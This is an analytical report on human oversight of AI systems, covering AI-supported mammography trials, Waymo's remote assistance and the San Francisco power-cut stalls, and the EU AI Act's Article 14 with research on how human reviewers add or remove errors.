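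Lång and colleagues reported how the scores turned out among the first 80,033 women, half of whom were in the AI-supported group:

| Risk score | Examinations | Radiologists | Cancers found | Cancers per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 30,464 | 1 | 6 | 0.2 |
| 8–9 | 6,351 | 1 | 30 | 4.7 |
| 10 | 2,875 | 2 | 208 | 72.3 |

The 490 examinations with the highest risk included 136 of the 244 cancers.

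### Cancers found and readings saved

The first analysis was a safety check. The researchers could have stopped the trial if AI-supported reading had found only 3 cancers per 1,000 women. It found 6.1, compared with 5.1 for double reading, a difference that just missed statistical significance.

*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported the screening results for all but 19 of the 105,934 women. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) added the cancers that appeared later. The ranges in brackets are 95 per cent confidence intervals, which indicate how uncertain each figure is because of chance.

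| | AI-supported reading | Double reading | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 | |
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 | 6.4 (5.7–7.1) | 5.0 (4.4–5.6) | 1.29 (1.09–1.51) |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 | 1.08 (0.99–1.17) |
| Women recalled who had no cancer | 772 | 765 | 1.01 (0.91–1.11) |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 | 0.56 |
| Cancers between screenings, per 1,000 | 1.55 (1.23–1.92) | 1.76 (1.42–2.15) | 0.88 (0.65–1.18) |

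With AI support, radiologists recalled 83 more women and found 76 more cancers, so there were almost no additional false alarms. They also did 48,444 fewer readings, a reduction of 44.2 per cent. Nobody measured the time saved, but it would be about 970 hours at the 50 examinations an hour that Lång and colleagues assumed. The software costs money, and the researchers have yet to report whether using it is cost-effective.

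### Cancers that appeared between screenings

The trial's main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next screening, or within two years if no further screening is due. These cancers tend to be more aggressive than those found at screening. Lång told Live Science that their rate is a very good stand-in for deaths from breast cancer, which take much longer to count.

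MASAI was a non-inferiority trial, designed to show that the new method was not worse than the old one by more than a fixed margin. The researchers set the margin at 20 per cent more interval cancers, partly because the new method would save so much reading. At the rate in the double-reading group, that would be about one extra interval cancer for every 2,800 women.

The AI-supported group had 82 interval cancers and the control group had 93. The confidence interval for the ratio had an upper bound of 1.18, just under the limit of 1.20, so the trial met its goal.

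The ecancer news report *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) says that AI support reduced interval cancers by 12 per cent. The researchers did observe that difference, but the confidence interval runs from 35 per cent fewer to 18 per cent more. The trial is good evidence that interval cancers did not become much more common, but it does not establish that they became rarer. The same caution applies to the smaller counts within these totals, such as 38 large tumours against 48.

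### What the trial compared

A radiologist read every image, so the trial did not test software clearing examinations by itself. Gommers told ecancer that the study does not support replacing professionals with AI.

Readers of the lowest-scoring examinations found only 6 cancers in 30,464 readings, but without a reader, those six women would have received a normal result. Readers could also use information that was not in the image. Of the 440 women they recalled with scores of 1 to 9, 114 had reported a symptom, such as a lump.

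Radiologists also added errors. Only 36 of those 440 women had cancer, so 404 were recalled unnecessarily. Among examinations that scored 10, radiologists recalled 416 women, of whom 208 had cancer. The 440 women therefore accounted for about two thirds of the false alarms but only 15 per cent of the cancers. If a low score had counted as a normal result, the radiologists would have introduced about 11 errors for every one they corrected. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much worse a missed cancer is than an unnecessary recall.

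The trial also can't show which part of the new method accounts for the additional cancers detected, because the AI-supported group differed from the other in the number of readers, the visible scores, the marks, and the instruction to recall women in the top 1 per cent.

Extra readers cannot explain the result, because no examination had more than the usual two. Readers may have noticed more because of the marks, or recalled more women because of the scores or the instruction. Lång and colleagues expected the scores to have an effect. A radiologist is likely to recall women more readily when they know that one examination in 14 on a list shows cancer than when they know that cancer is very rare on it. The researchers deliberately used people's tendency to follow software, which is usually a concern.

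Separating these effects would take a trial with more groups, such as one that used the scores to assign readers but showed no marks. The radiologists also rolled a die before each session to decide which group to read, so they knew which group it was, and this may have affected how carefully they read.

The results do support giving high-risk examinations a larger share of radiologists' attention. Hospitals that adopt the whole method can have one radiologist instead of two read the other examinations without finding fewer cancers overall, at least under conditions like those in Malmö.

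### One hospital and one product

All the readings took place at one hospital, with one make of mammography machine and one AI program. Lång and colleagues acknowledged this, but expected differences between programs to matter less than differences between radiologists. Those differences are also a problem for the trial, because its 16 radiologists were unusually experienced. Fourteen had worked in breast imaging for more than five years, and 12 read at least 5,000 examinations a year.

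Only radiologists with more than two years of experience could read alone in the AI-supported group. Since the rule excluded only one of the 16 radiologists, the researchers doubted that it much affected the comparison. But they accepted that hospitals with less experienced staff might get different results, and that the requirement for reading alone would probably need revising.

The program has also changed since the trial. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared two versions on past examinations from Norway. The newer version gave its top score to 93.5 per cent of the cancers radiologists found at screening, up from 87.1 per cent. For interval cancers, the figure stayed at about 45 per cent. The update would therefore send two readers more of the cancers that radiologists already find, but no more of the ones they miss. The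 MASAI researchers plan to store their images to test later versions against the known outcomes.

### Possible overdiagnosis

Screening finds some cancers that would never have caused harm, and women treated for them undergo unnecessary surgery or radiotherapy. This overdiagnosis is a particular concern with in situ cancers, which have not spread into the surrounding tissue. AI-supported reading found 68 of these, compared with 45 for double reading, a ratio of 1.51 (1.03–2.19).

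In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to interim safety analysis of randomised trial* (2023), Stephen Duffy, a professor of cancer screening, wanted to know the grades of the tumours, because low-grade ones are the least likely to become dangerous. Hernström and colleagues later reported that the AI-supported group had 12 more in situ cancers of the highest grade and no more of the lowest. AI-supported screening also found 53 more invasive cancers, most of them small. A European expert panel, in *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, took the small size of the additional tumours as a sign of real benefit rather than overdiagnosis.

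Size is weak evidence because a harmless tumour would probably be small too. The grades are more reassuring, but the totals don't settle the question. Because a computer assigned the women at random, both groups probably had about the same number of cancers at the start. If the 76 additional cancers would otherwise all have been diagnosed before the next screening, the AI-supported group should have had about 76 fewer interval cancers, but it had 11 fewer.

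The other 65 may be slow-growing cancers that the next screening would have caught, or ones that would never have caused harm. In the first case, radiologists should find fewer cancers in the AI-supported group at the next screening. Lång and colleagues said later screening rounds would show whether this happens.

The same uncertainty affects the trial's figures for sensitivity, the share of all known cancers that screening found. Sensitivity was 80.5 per cent (76.4–84.2) with AI support and 73.8 per cent (68.9–78.3) without it. An overdiagnosed cancer counts as a success, so any overdiagnosis would make the improvement look larger than it was.

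### Clearing images without a radiologist

The Spanish trial AITIC, published in March 2026, tested the step that MASAI left out. OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis* reports that Elías-Cabot and colleagues used the same version of Transpara on the examinations of 31,301 women in Córdoba. The software classed examinations scoring 1 to 7 as normal, and two radiologists read the rest with its help. Every examination also went through ordinary double reading, so the researchers could see what the software would have missed.

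The software cleared 19,917 examinations, which reduced readings by 63.6 per cent. The AI strategy found 228 cancers, compared with 198 for double reading. An abstract on cancer.fr gives the increase as 15.2 per cent (6.6–24.4).

But the AI strategy also recalled 14.8 per cent more women (9.0–20.6), well over the 5 per cent margin the researchers had set. That was about 220 more recalls for 30 more cancers detected, a much worse ratio than in MASAI. The extra recalls came from the examinations that people read, because the software could clear women but not recall them.

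Double reading found 24 cancers that the AI strategy missed. Eleven were in examinations the software had cleared, and the other 13 were in examinations two radiologists had read with its help. To find the 11, radiologists had to read 19,917 examinations twice. At 50 readings an hour, that is about 72 hours of work for each cancer.

Nine of the 11 were in examinations that used tomosynthesis, a technique that builds a three-dimensional picture from several X-rays, or about 1 per 1,000 cleared tomosynthesis examinations. The rate for ordinary mammograms was 2 in roughly 10,800, or 0.2 per 1,000, the same rate at which MASAI's single readers found cancers among women with these scores. The numbers are small, but they suggest that a hospital should not assume a cutoff that works for one kind of image will work for another.

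A Norwegian study of 30,724 past tomosynthesis examinations produced a similar estimate of the reduction in workload. *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (Yao and Chae, 2026) reports that if radiologists had read only the high-risk examinations, they would have done about 70 per cent less reading and missed 2.7 per cent of the cancers found at screening. The estimate was calculated from old records, so it does not show how radiologists would read if every examination on their list were high-risk.

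AITIC used live screening, but it could not measure the effect on interval cancers because every woman went through both strategies. To find out whether leaving out the reader for low-risk images leads to more interval cancers, researchers would have to randomly assign women to screening with or without that reader and follow both groups as MASAI did.

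## Driverless taxis and their remote assistants

A mammogram can wait in a queue, but a driverless taxi that needs a person's help may be standing at a junction with traffic behind it, so the help has to come within seconds. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, employs remote assistants to provide this help. Such a service is cheap to staff only if rare cases arrive one at a time, as the long tail argument assumes.

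### A question from the car

Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) gives the example of a construction site where the traffic cones stand in an unusual pattern. The car sends an assistant a question, such as which lane the cones close. The assistant can watch the car's live video, rewind it, and look at a 3D view of what the car has detected. In harder cases, the assistant can tell the car to use a particular lane or suggest a path. On one narrow, blocked street, an assistant guided a car into a private driveway, which the software normally avoids, to make room for a truck.

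The software drives the whole time. It checks each suggestion from a remote assistant against the current surroundings and can delay or reject it, for example if a cyclist is about to cross the suggested path. The answer often arrives after the car has stopped needing it. If the car cannot continue even with help, Waymo sends someone to collect it.

In remote driving, by contrast, a person steers and brakes from a distance. Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies in February 2026 whether they allowed this. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, replied that its staff could only give advice, and that a truck would make a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway, if it got no answer. Waymo said that it did not use remote drivers either, and that it had a tool for moving a stopped car at 2 miles an hour onto the shoulder of a fast road but had used it only in training. Tesla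 lets its staff drive a car remotely at up to 10 miles an hour as a last resort.

Koopman (2026), in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, rejects the distinction between remote drivers and remote assistants. He argues that all robotaxis have remote drivers and should be judged by whether the car and the assistant are safe enough together. But the distinction affects what happens when help is slow. A remotely driven car needs someone to react at once, while Waymo's car can stop and wait. Stopping may keep its passengers safe but block an ambulance behind it.

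### How many cars each assistant covers

In 2023, Kyle Vogt, the head of General Motors' driverless taxi company Cruise, wrote that people were assisting its cars 2 to 4 per cent of the time. According to Gizmodo, the company added that an assistance session typically occurred every four to five miles. Cruise had one assistant for every 15 to 20 driverless cars, according to The Truth About Cars' *Shocker*. That ratio is consistent with Vogt's figures, since 15 cars that need help 2 per cent of the time would keep an assistant busy for 30 per cent of a shift, and 20 cars that need it 4 per cent of the time would do so for 80 per cent.

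Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 assistants on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. The fleet includes cars that are parked or charging. If only half of it were on the road, there would be 21 cars per assistant, close to Cruise's figure. The 70 include a team that deals with collisions and the police, but not the people who talk to passengers or collect stranded cars. Not every assistant is trained to answer every kind of request.

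Miles driven per hour of assistance is a better measure. With 70 assistants on duty at all times, Waymo uses 11,760 hours of their work a week. In that week, its cars drive more than four million miles and complete 400,000 paid trips, or about 340 miles and 34 trips for each hour of an assistant's work. If an assistant cost $30 an hour, the help would add about 88 cents to the cost of a trip.

Waymo's figure of 70 remote assistants shows that help takes little labour on an average day, but not how often the cars need it. If an answer takes 30 seconds, one assistant can give 120 an hour, so 70 could in principle keep up even if every car sent a request every three miles. The newsletter Understanding AI, quoted by Human Progress, called 70 a surprisingly small number with big implications for Waymo's commercial viability.

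### Training, distance and the connection

Unlike VizWiz and Chorus, which took whoever accepted a task, Waymo requires its assistants to have a driving licence and five years with a clean record. They practise on recordings of real events and pass a separate test for each kind of request. According to Waymo's reply to Markey, assistants who make a mistake must have more training before they return to live work, and everyone must requalify every six months.

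Waymo has remote-assistance centres in Arizona, Michigan and two cities in the Philippines, so that others can take over if one fails. About half the assistants work in the Philippines. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, objects that these assistants hold Philippine driving licences instead of American ones, and points out that none of the other six companies uses staff abroad. Waymo replied that the assistants learn the road rules of the cities they serve and that its American team handles the most complex emergencies. Neither the report nor Waymo's reply compares the error rates of the Philippine and American assistants, which would be the best evidence of whether location matters.

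The report also criticises the delay. A signal typically takes 150 milliseconds to travel one way between a Waymo car and an American centre, and 250 milliseconds for a centre abroad. A car going 25 miles an hour covers about 9 feet in 250 milliseconds. That delay would matter to someone steering the car, but much less to someone working out which lane the cones close. The assistant takes longer than that to read and think, since Waymo says the average time from request to advice is "a matter of seconds".

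All seven companies assured Markey that their software would ignore dangerous advice. But his office cites a case investigated by the National Transportation Safety Board in which a human assistant gave a Waymo car wrong information, the software did not catch the error, and the car illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out.

The assistants also depend on a working connection. Waymo's cars are designed to find a safe place to pull over if they lose it, so poor mobile coverage can end a trip. An earthquake that damaged the network could cut off every car in a city. An intruder could also use the connection to interfere with the cars. Waymo encrypts it, requires staff to log in with a physical security device and bans personal electronics from the operations floor. The software's ability to refuse an unsafe path limits the harm an intruder could do, though the school bus incident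 shows that this protection can fail.

### The San Francisco power cut

On Saturday 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark. Waymo's software treats a dark light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, so the cars could handle the junctions. But they sometimes sent a remote assistant a request to confirm that it was safe to go, and waited for the answer. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company introduced these confirmations as a precaution in its early days.

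Waymo (2026) gave a timeline in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission. Some traffic lights failed as early as noon, but the cars had no notable trouble with them for several hours. At about 5 p.m., requests for confirmation rose well above normal. Answers slowed, and some of the cars waiting for them blocked junctions that were already congested. At about 5:55 p.m., Waymo suspended its service and stepped up efforts to park the cars or bring them back.

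*Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage* (Mijares Torres, 2025) describes videos of cars stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing. TTNews reported that one passenger tried for about three minutes to reach customer support, then got out and walked.

The *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) describe trouble earlier in the afternoon. The first fire crew to reach the substation, at 2:20 p.m., found a Waymo car blocking traffic and lost time moving it. Another stopped car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times between about 3 and 8 p.m. and spent more than two and a half hours on the line, most of it on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. Incident reports peaked between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended the service, presumably because hundreds of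 cars still had to get off the streets.

The hotline was also staffed by people, and the same event overloaded it, so callers who could have reported the blocked streets were waiting in a queue too.

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars were in the affected area at some point. They crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer. More than 96 per cent of those stops ended with the car driving on by itself. The county transportation authority, SFCTA, counts at least 63 cases in which someone had to retrieve a car. Its figure of more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis is actually the number of stops, and some cars stopped more than once. Waymo points out that the 1,593 stops include ordinary traffic delays. None of these accounts includes the number of requests for confirmation, so nobody outside the company can work out how often a dark traffic light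 led to one.

Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dead traffic lights. It can also mark a whole region as having a power cut, which tells the cars why the lights are dark. At a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo's product director, Chinmay Jain, said that cars in such a region "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance" (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). Bilal Mahmood, a member of the city's Board of Supervisors, also wanted more assistants, according to The Voice of San Francisco. Waymo declined to say when its capacity would increase.

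Waymo's solution is similar to Revolt's treatment of cartoon cats. The company makes one decision for all the junctions instead of having a person answer the same question about each one.

### One event, hundreds of requests

When requests are unrelated, a small staff can serve a large fleet, because many cars rarely need help at once. If 800 cars each send one request an hour on average, and each request takes an assistant 45 seconds to answer, that makes 600 minutes of work an hour, enough to keep 10 people busy. With 20 assistants on duty, or one for every 40 cars, a standard queueing formula related to the one for standby pools predicts that only about 1 request in 270 will have to wait.

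Then the power fails, and each car sends a request after every 15 minutes of driving. If no car had to wait, the fleet would send 3,200 requests an hour, but 20 assistants can answer only 1,600. After 15 minutes, about 250 cars are waiting. The queue stops growing at 400 cars, half the fleet, because the 400 still moving send only 1,600 requests an hour. Each car then drives for 15 minutes and waits for 15.

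In this example, half the cars stop because requests have become four times as frequent. The questions are no harder than usual, and the assistants make no mistakes.

A real fleet would behave differently in some ways. Waymo's assistants served six cities, most of which still had power, so more assistants could attend to San Francisco. Traffic jams also slow the cars, so they reach fewer dark traffic lights. But a stopped car can block others and cause them to request help too.

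Preventing the queue with staff alone would mean keeping at least 40 assistants on duty all year, twice the usual number, for an event that may last one evening. Calling in extra people is cheaper, but they would have to be trained and online within minutes. The cars could also stop asking for confirmation when the queue gets long. The deferral rule weighs the risk of an error against the delay caused by asking a person. In a power cut, that delay grows with every car already waiting, so a threshold that is sensible for a single car at an unlit traffic light can be far too cautious when hundreds need help.

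Sharing assistants between cities saves money as long as the cities have emergencies at different times. Sharing would not help if a software fault affected the whole fleet. According to LexisNexis, Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, argued after the power cut that regulators should demand proof that the companies can handle an earthquake.

San Francisco also had an earlier warning. On 8 June 2025, its dispatchers called Waymo's hotline five times and spent 38 minutes on the line, but got no effective response until the mayor texted the company.

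### Fewer requests per mile

Waymo told Markey that improvements to its software had "materially reduced" the number of requests per mile, and that it expected this to continue. The claim is plausible, since engineers can use each type of request to decide what to work on next. But Waymo withheld the figures, calling them trade secrets. The other six companies also refused to say how often people help their cars. Cruise's numbers from 2023 cover only its own cars, so they cannot show a trend for Waymo.

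Markey's office argues that the public cannot judge how autonomous the cars are without these figures. Waymo replies that the raw number of requests is a poor measure of how well the software drives, because the cars resolve most of them before an assistant answers. The objection is fair, but Waymo could address it by publishing the share of requests in which the answer changed what the car did, a figure Markey had also asked for.

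As evidence of safety, Waymo cites its first 127 million driverless miles, in which its cars had 90 per cent fewer crashes involving serious injury or worse than human drivers in the same areas. This answers Koopman's question about the car and the assistant together, at least for crashes. It does not show what the assistants contribute, because there is no comparison with the same cars driving without them. It also does not count other incidents, such as delaying an ambulance.

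Even if requests per mile fall, a fleet may become more vulnerable to an emergency that affects many cars at once. Suppose better software cuts ordinary requests in the example to one every four hours. Eight assistants can then provide about the same service as 20 did before. But if the cars still send a request every 15 minutes during a power cut, eight assistants can answer only 640 an hour.

| Ordinary requests per car | Assistants on duty | Requests that wait on an ordinary day | Cars standing still in a power cut |
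|---|---|---|---|
| One an hour | 20 | 0.4% | 400 of 800 |
| One every four hours | 8 | 0.5% | 640 of 800 |

A company that adjusts its staff to the average number of requests, as Waymo says it will, therefore loses spare capacity as its software improves. It has to either improve the software for emergencies that affect many cars at once too, or keep more people than it needs on an ordinary day. Waymo has improved its software for power cuts, but it learned that its precaution was a problem only after a power cut happened.

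### Rules and incidents in 2026

Emergency crews have still had to move cars themselves. Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026) describes a police officer in Austin who climbed into a Waymo car and drove it into a garage. With the company's help, he took nearly a minute to switch off the automated driving and move the car, and Waymo says the whole episode lasted less than three minutes.

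EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026) reports that Texas will require licences and emergency response plans. In California, Mahmood contrasted the 50-minute wait with the 30-second response that he said the law required. In July, Representative Kevin Mullin introduced a federal bill to keep driverless cars from impeding emergency services, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *New federal bill introduced by Bay Area lawmaker targets robotaxis* (2026). Markey also planned a bill that would set standards for assistants' location, qualifications and signal delay, and require reports on their work. Of these measures, emergency plans most directly address what went wrong in December, since a faster signal or an American licence would not have shortened the queue much.

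By August, Waymo was operating in 15 American cities, and its cars kept meeting situations they had no script for, according to The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026). On 11 November, California banned the cars from its freeways because of two incidents, described in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026). Three cars had entered a closed construction zone, and another had tried to pass highway patrol officers who were slowing traffic. Waymo then suspended freeway driving nationwide.

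Waymo also issued a recall, through a software update, for problems with closed freeway lanes and with junctions where a person directs traffic, according to Hogan's *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*. Neither Paoletto nor Hogan mentions a request for help in these incidents. If the cars sent no requests, extra assistants would have made no difference, because the software had not detected that the cars needed help.

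The problem in December was the opposite, with cars requesting help at junctions they could usually handle. Reducing these requests shortens the queue but leaves more decisions to the software, including some it may get wrong. During the power cut, police officers had to direct traffic at some dark junctions. A car that treats every dark traffic light as a four-way stop without requesting help still has to detect an officer's hand signals.

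## The EU's human oversight rule and the experiments that test it

Waymo decides when its cars should ask a person for help, and it can drop a precaution that causes more trouble than it prevents. Organisations that use AI for sensitive decisions in the European Union will soon have less choice, because the EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, requires human oversight of the systems it classes as high-risk.

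### What Article 14 requires

The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the current text of the rule. The provider, usually the company that develops the system, must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, these overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, notice when it behaves oddly and interpret its output correctly. They must be able to disregard or reverse any output, or decide not to use the system at all. They also need a stop button or something similar to halt the system safely.

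The article requires that overseers be able to "remain aware" of automation bias (the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output), especially when the system makes recommendations and people make the decisions.

Under Article 14, the amount of oversight depends on the system's risks, its autonomy and how an organisation uses it, and a person does not generally have to check every decision. The rule is stricter for remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd. Nobody may act on a match until two competent people have separately confirmed it, but EU or national law can waive this requirement for the police and for border, migration and asylum authorities.

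A system can be high-risk because its use is listed in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex III*, which covers biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration and justice. For example, the European Commission's *Education and vocational training* page includes software that decides who gets into a school or university. A system can also be high-risk because it is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, under Annex I. Software that reads mammograms would probably count.

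According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, the Commission's draft guidelines say that human involvement does not affect whether a system is high-risk, but is necessary for complying with the rules.

Article 14 writes the reality check argument into law. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) explains that the Act has other requirements for high-risk systems, including accuracy, robustness and data governance. Article 14 particularly targets risks that remain after a provider has met those requirements. Lawmakers therefore assumed that a system could meet every other requirement and still make harmful mistakes, and that people could prevent some of them. Article 14 does not specify how many mistakes an overseer should catch or how many new ones they may introduce.

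### A delayed start

As of December 2026, nobody has to comply with Article 14 yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* amended the Act in July and postponed the duty to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for products under Annex I. Systems already on the market by those dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but providers and users of those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

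Late technical standards were one reason for the delay. The European Parliament's *AI Act* timeline reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management. The Act presumes that a system built to such a standard meets the matching requirement. A standard on oversight could therefore settle what "effectively" means, but none is ready.

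The amendment also relaxed a general duty on training. Organisations previously had to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI, but now they only have to take measures to support this. The duty towards overseers is more demanding. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, an organisation using a high-risk system must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them the necessary support.

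### Green's two objections

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) examined 41 laws, guidelines and other documents, including the Commission's original proposal for the AI Act. Twenty restricted decisions made "solely" by a machine, 14 emphasised human discretion and 7 called for "meaningful" human involvement. Green first objects that people usually cannot do what these policies expect of them.

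An organisation can easily get around a rule against solely automated decisions by having an employee approve whatever the software decides. The AI Act avoids this loophole, at least under the draft guidelines, because a high-risk system stays high-risk regardless of what the employee does.

Giving people real discretion does not guarantee good decisions either. London police using live facial recognition judged its matches correct three times as often as they were. American judges made the opposite mistake with software that estimates a defendant's risk of reoffending or missing trial, often detaining people it recommended releasing. They were also often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same score. A judge may have reasons for detaining someone that the score leaves out, so not every override is an error, but such reasons would not easily explain the racial difference.

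Policies that call for meaningful oversight rely on people understanding the software, often with the help of explanations. Green cites experiments in which explanations led people to trust even incorrect recommendations, and another in which showing people how a model worked made them worse at detecting its errors. Automation bias also persisted after training and explicit instructions to check the machine.

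The evidence is mixed. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, child welfare staff overrode many of the errors made by software that helps them decide which families to investigate. Much of the other research consists of experiments with simulated decisions and predates current AI models.

The second objection is that oversight can make a bad system acceptable and shift the blame for its mistakes. Green's example of the first problem is *State v. Loomis*, in which Wisconsin's supreme court allowed judges to consult a risk score called COMPAS when sentencing. The court had concerns about the score's accuracy but relied on judges to use their discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that this reasoning is contradictory, because the score is useful only if it changes some sentences, and it then has to be good enough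 to justify changing them.

The example of blame comes from Detroit, where police arrested a Black man because of an incorrect facial recognition match. The companies behind the system blamed its users. The police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, and the department disciplined a detective and a commanding officer. Yet the chief had said that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time, and the department's leaders had chosen to use it.

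At that error rate, 960 of every 1,000 matches would be wrong. If a reviewer rejected 60 per cent of those and confirmed nearly all the right ones, 384 wrong matches would remain alongside about 39 right ones. That would be a large improvement on the software alone, but about nine in ten confirmed matches would still be wrong. Evidence that review improves a system is therefore not enough to show that anyone should use it. Green would require agencies to justify both the software and the oversight with evidence beforehand.

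### Bainbridge's impossible task

Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which is mainly about people who run industrial plants, explains why overseeing a machine is hard. A designer who considers these operators unreliable automates as much as possible and leaves them the tasks that proved too difficult to automate. The operators also have to watch the machine and take over when it fails.

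Automation makes it harder for operators to take over from the system. Skills fade without practice, so someone who used to run the plant well may handle the controls like a beginner after a long period of watching. Operators also usually take over when something has gone wrong, which takes more skill than usual. Those who ran a plant by hand might come in 15 to 30 minutes before taking over to get a feel for what it was doing, but someone responding to a sudden failure does not have that time.

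Watching is no easier, because experiments had shown that even highly motivated people cannot stay focused for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. An alarm can replace the watching, but then somebody has to notice if the alarm stops working. Requiring operators to keep a log does not solve the problem, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

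Bainbridge also argued that even an attentive operator faces "an impossible task" when asked to check the decisions of a computer that was installed because it makes better decisions than they do. The operator cannot redo the computer's work fast enough, so they can judge only whether the results seem acceptable.

An official who reviews benefit claims has some advantages over a plant operator, because the file does not change during the review and the work does not require quick reflexes. But errors may still be rare enough for attention to drift, and an official who only reviews decisions gets little practice at making them. Bainbridge worried that the automated plants of the time relied on skills their operators had gained from manual control, and that the next generation would not have those skills. The same could happen in an office whose first reviewers used to decide claims themselves.

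### How a careful reviewer can add errors

An official who corrects most of the software's mistakes can still increase the total number of errors by reversing correct decisions. Suppose the software gets 20 of 1,000 benefit claims wrong. If the official corrects 12 of those but wrongly reverses 3 per cent of the 980 correct decisions, or about 29, about 37 errors remain. The total rises whenever the official wrongly reverses more than 12 of the 980, or about 1.2 per cent.

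The 12 corrections might all help families whose claims the software wrongly refused, and the 29 new errors might all be payments to people who do not qualify. In that case, the review still does more good than harm if a wrongful refusal is at least two and a half times as bad as a wrongful payment.

This official adds errors by trusting the software too little, which is the opposite of the over-reliance that Article 14 warns about. An official who approved everything would leave the number of errors at 20. Some guidance Green found could make the problem worse, because it treats a decision as solely automated if reviewers agree with the software too often. When software is right 98 per cent of the time, a perfect reviewer would agree with it 98 per cent of the time, and would be hard to distinguish from one who approved everything without looking.

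Another safeguard Green mentions is to have a supervisor approve every override. The table shows what could happen if the supervisor is exactly as accurate as the official and judges each case independently.

| Who can reverse a decision | Errors corrected | Errors added | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| One official | 12 | 29 | 37 |
| The official, if the supervisor agrees | 7 | 1 | 14 |
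| Either of them alone | 17 | 58 | 61 |

Requiring a supervisor to agree to each reversal turns a harmful review into a useful one. It also adds little work, because the supervisor reads only the 41 cases that the official wants to reverse. But a supervisor who has read the official's reasons is not independent. A supervisor who approves 10 of the 12 justified reversals must approve fewer than 10 of the 29 unjustified ones for the review to reduce errors.

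Article 14's rule for biometric matches resembles the last row because either reviewer can block a match by not confirming it. The two reviewers would confirm only about 3 of the 20 false matches, but they would also block 58 of the 980 correct ones. That trade-off is reasonable when a false match could mean arresting the wrong person. Countries can exempt the police from the rule, so it may not apply to a case like the one in Detroit.

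### When people and AI do better together

These error rates are invented, but many experiments have measured whether people and AI perform better together than separately. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Every experiment measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together.

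They compared different kinds of scores using Hedges' g, which expresses the size of a difference as a number of standard deviations, a measure of how widely scores vary. By convention, 0.2 is a small difference and 0.5 a medium one. A negative value means the combination did worse.

| Combination compared with | Hedges' g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
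| The better of people and AI | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The better of the two, when choosing between options | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| The better of the two, when creating something | 0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| People alone, when they were better than the AI | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| AI alone, when it was better than people | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

AI usually helped people, but on average the more accurate of the two did better alone than the combination did. Combinations of people and AI did better at creating things such as text or images than at choosing between options. This difference was statistically significant, but the gain for creation tasks could be due to chance, since it is based on only 34 results.

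The last row is the most relevant to the reality check argument because it compares the same software with and without human review. When the AI was more accurate than people, involving a person made the results worse.

One of the included studies shows both outcomes. People made decisions with advice from an AI that was right 73 per cent of the time. When identifying fake hotel reviews, they were right 55 per cent of the time on their own and 69 per cent with the AI, so together they made 4 more errors per 100 reviews than the AI would have made alone. When classifying pictures of birds, people were right 81 per cent of the time on their own and 90 per cent with the AI, which meant 17 fewer errors per 100 pictures than the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the machine.

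This is a problem for Article 14, which applies whether or not the overseer performs better than the system. Organisations often adopt software because it outperforms their staff, and those are the cases in which giving a person the final say is most likely to make results worse.

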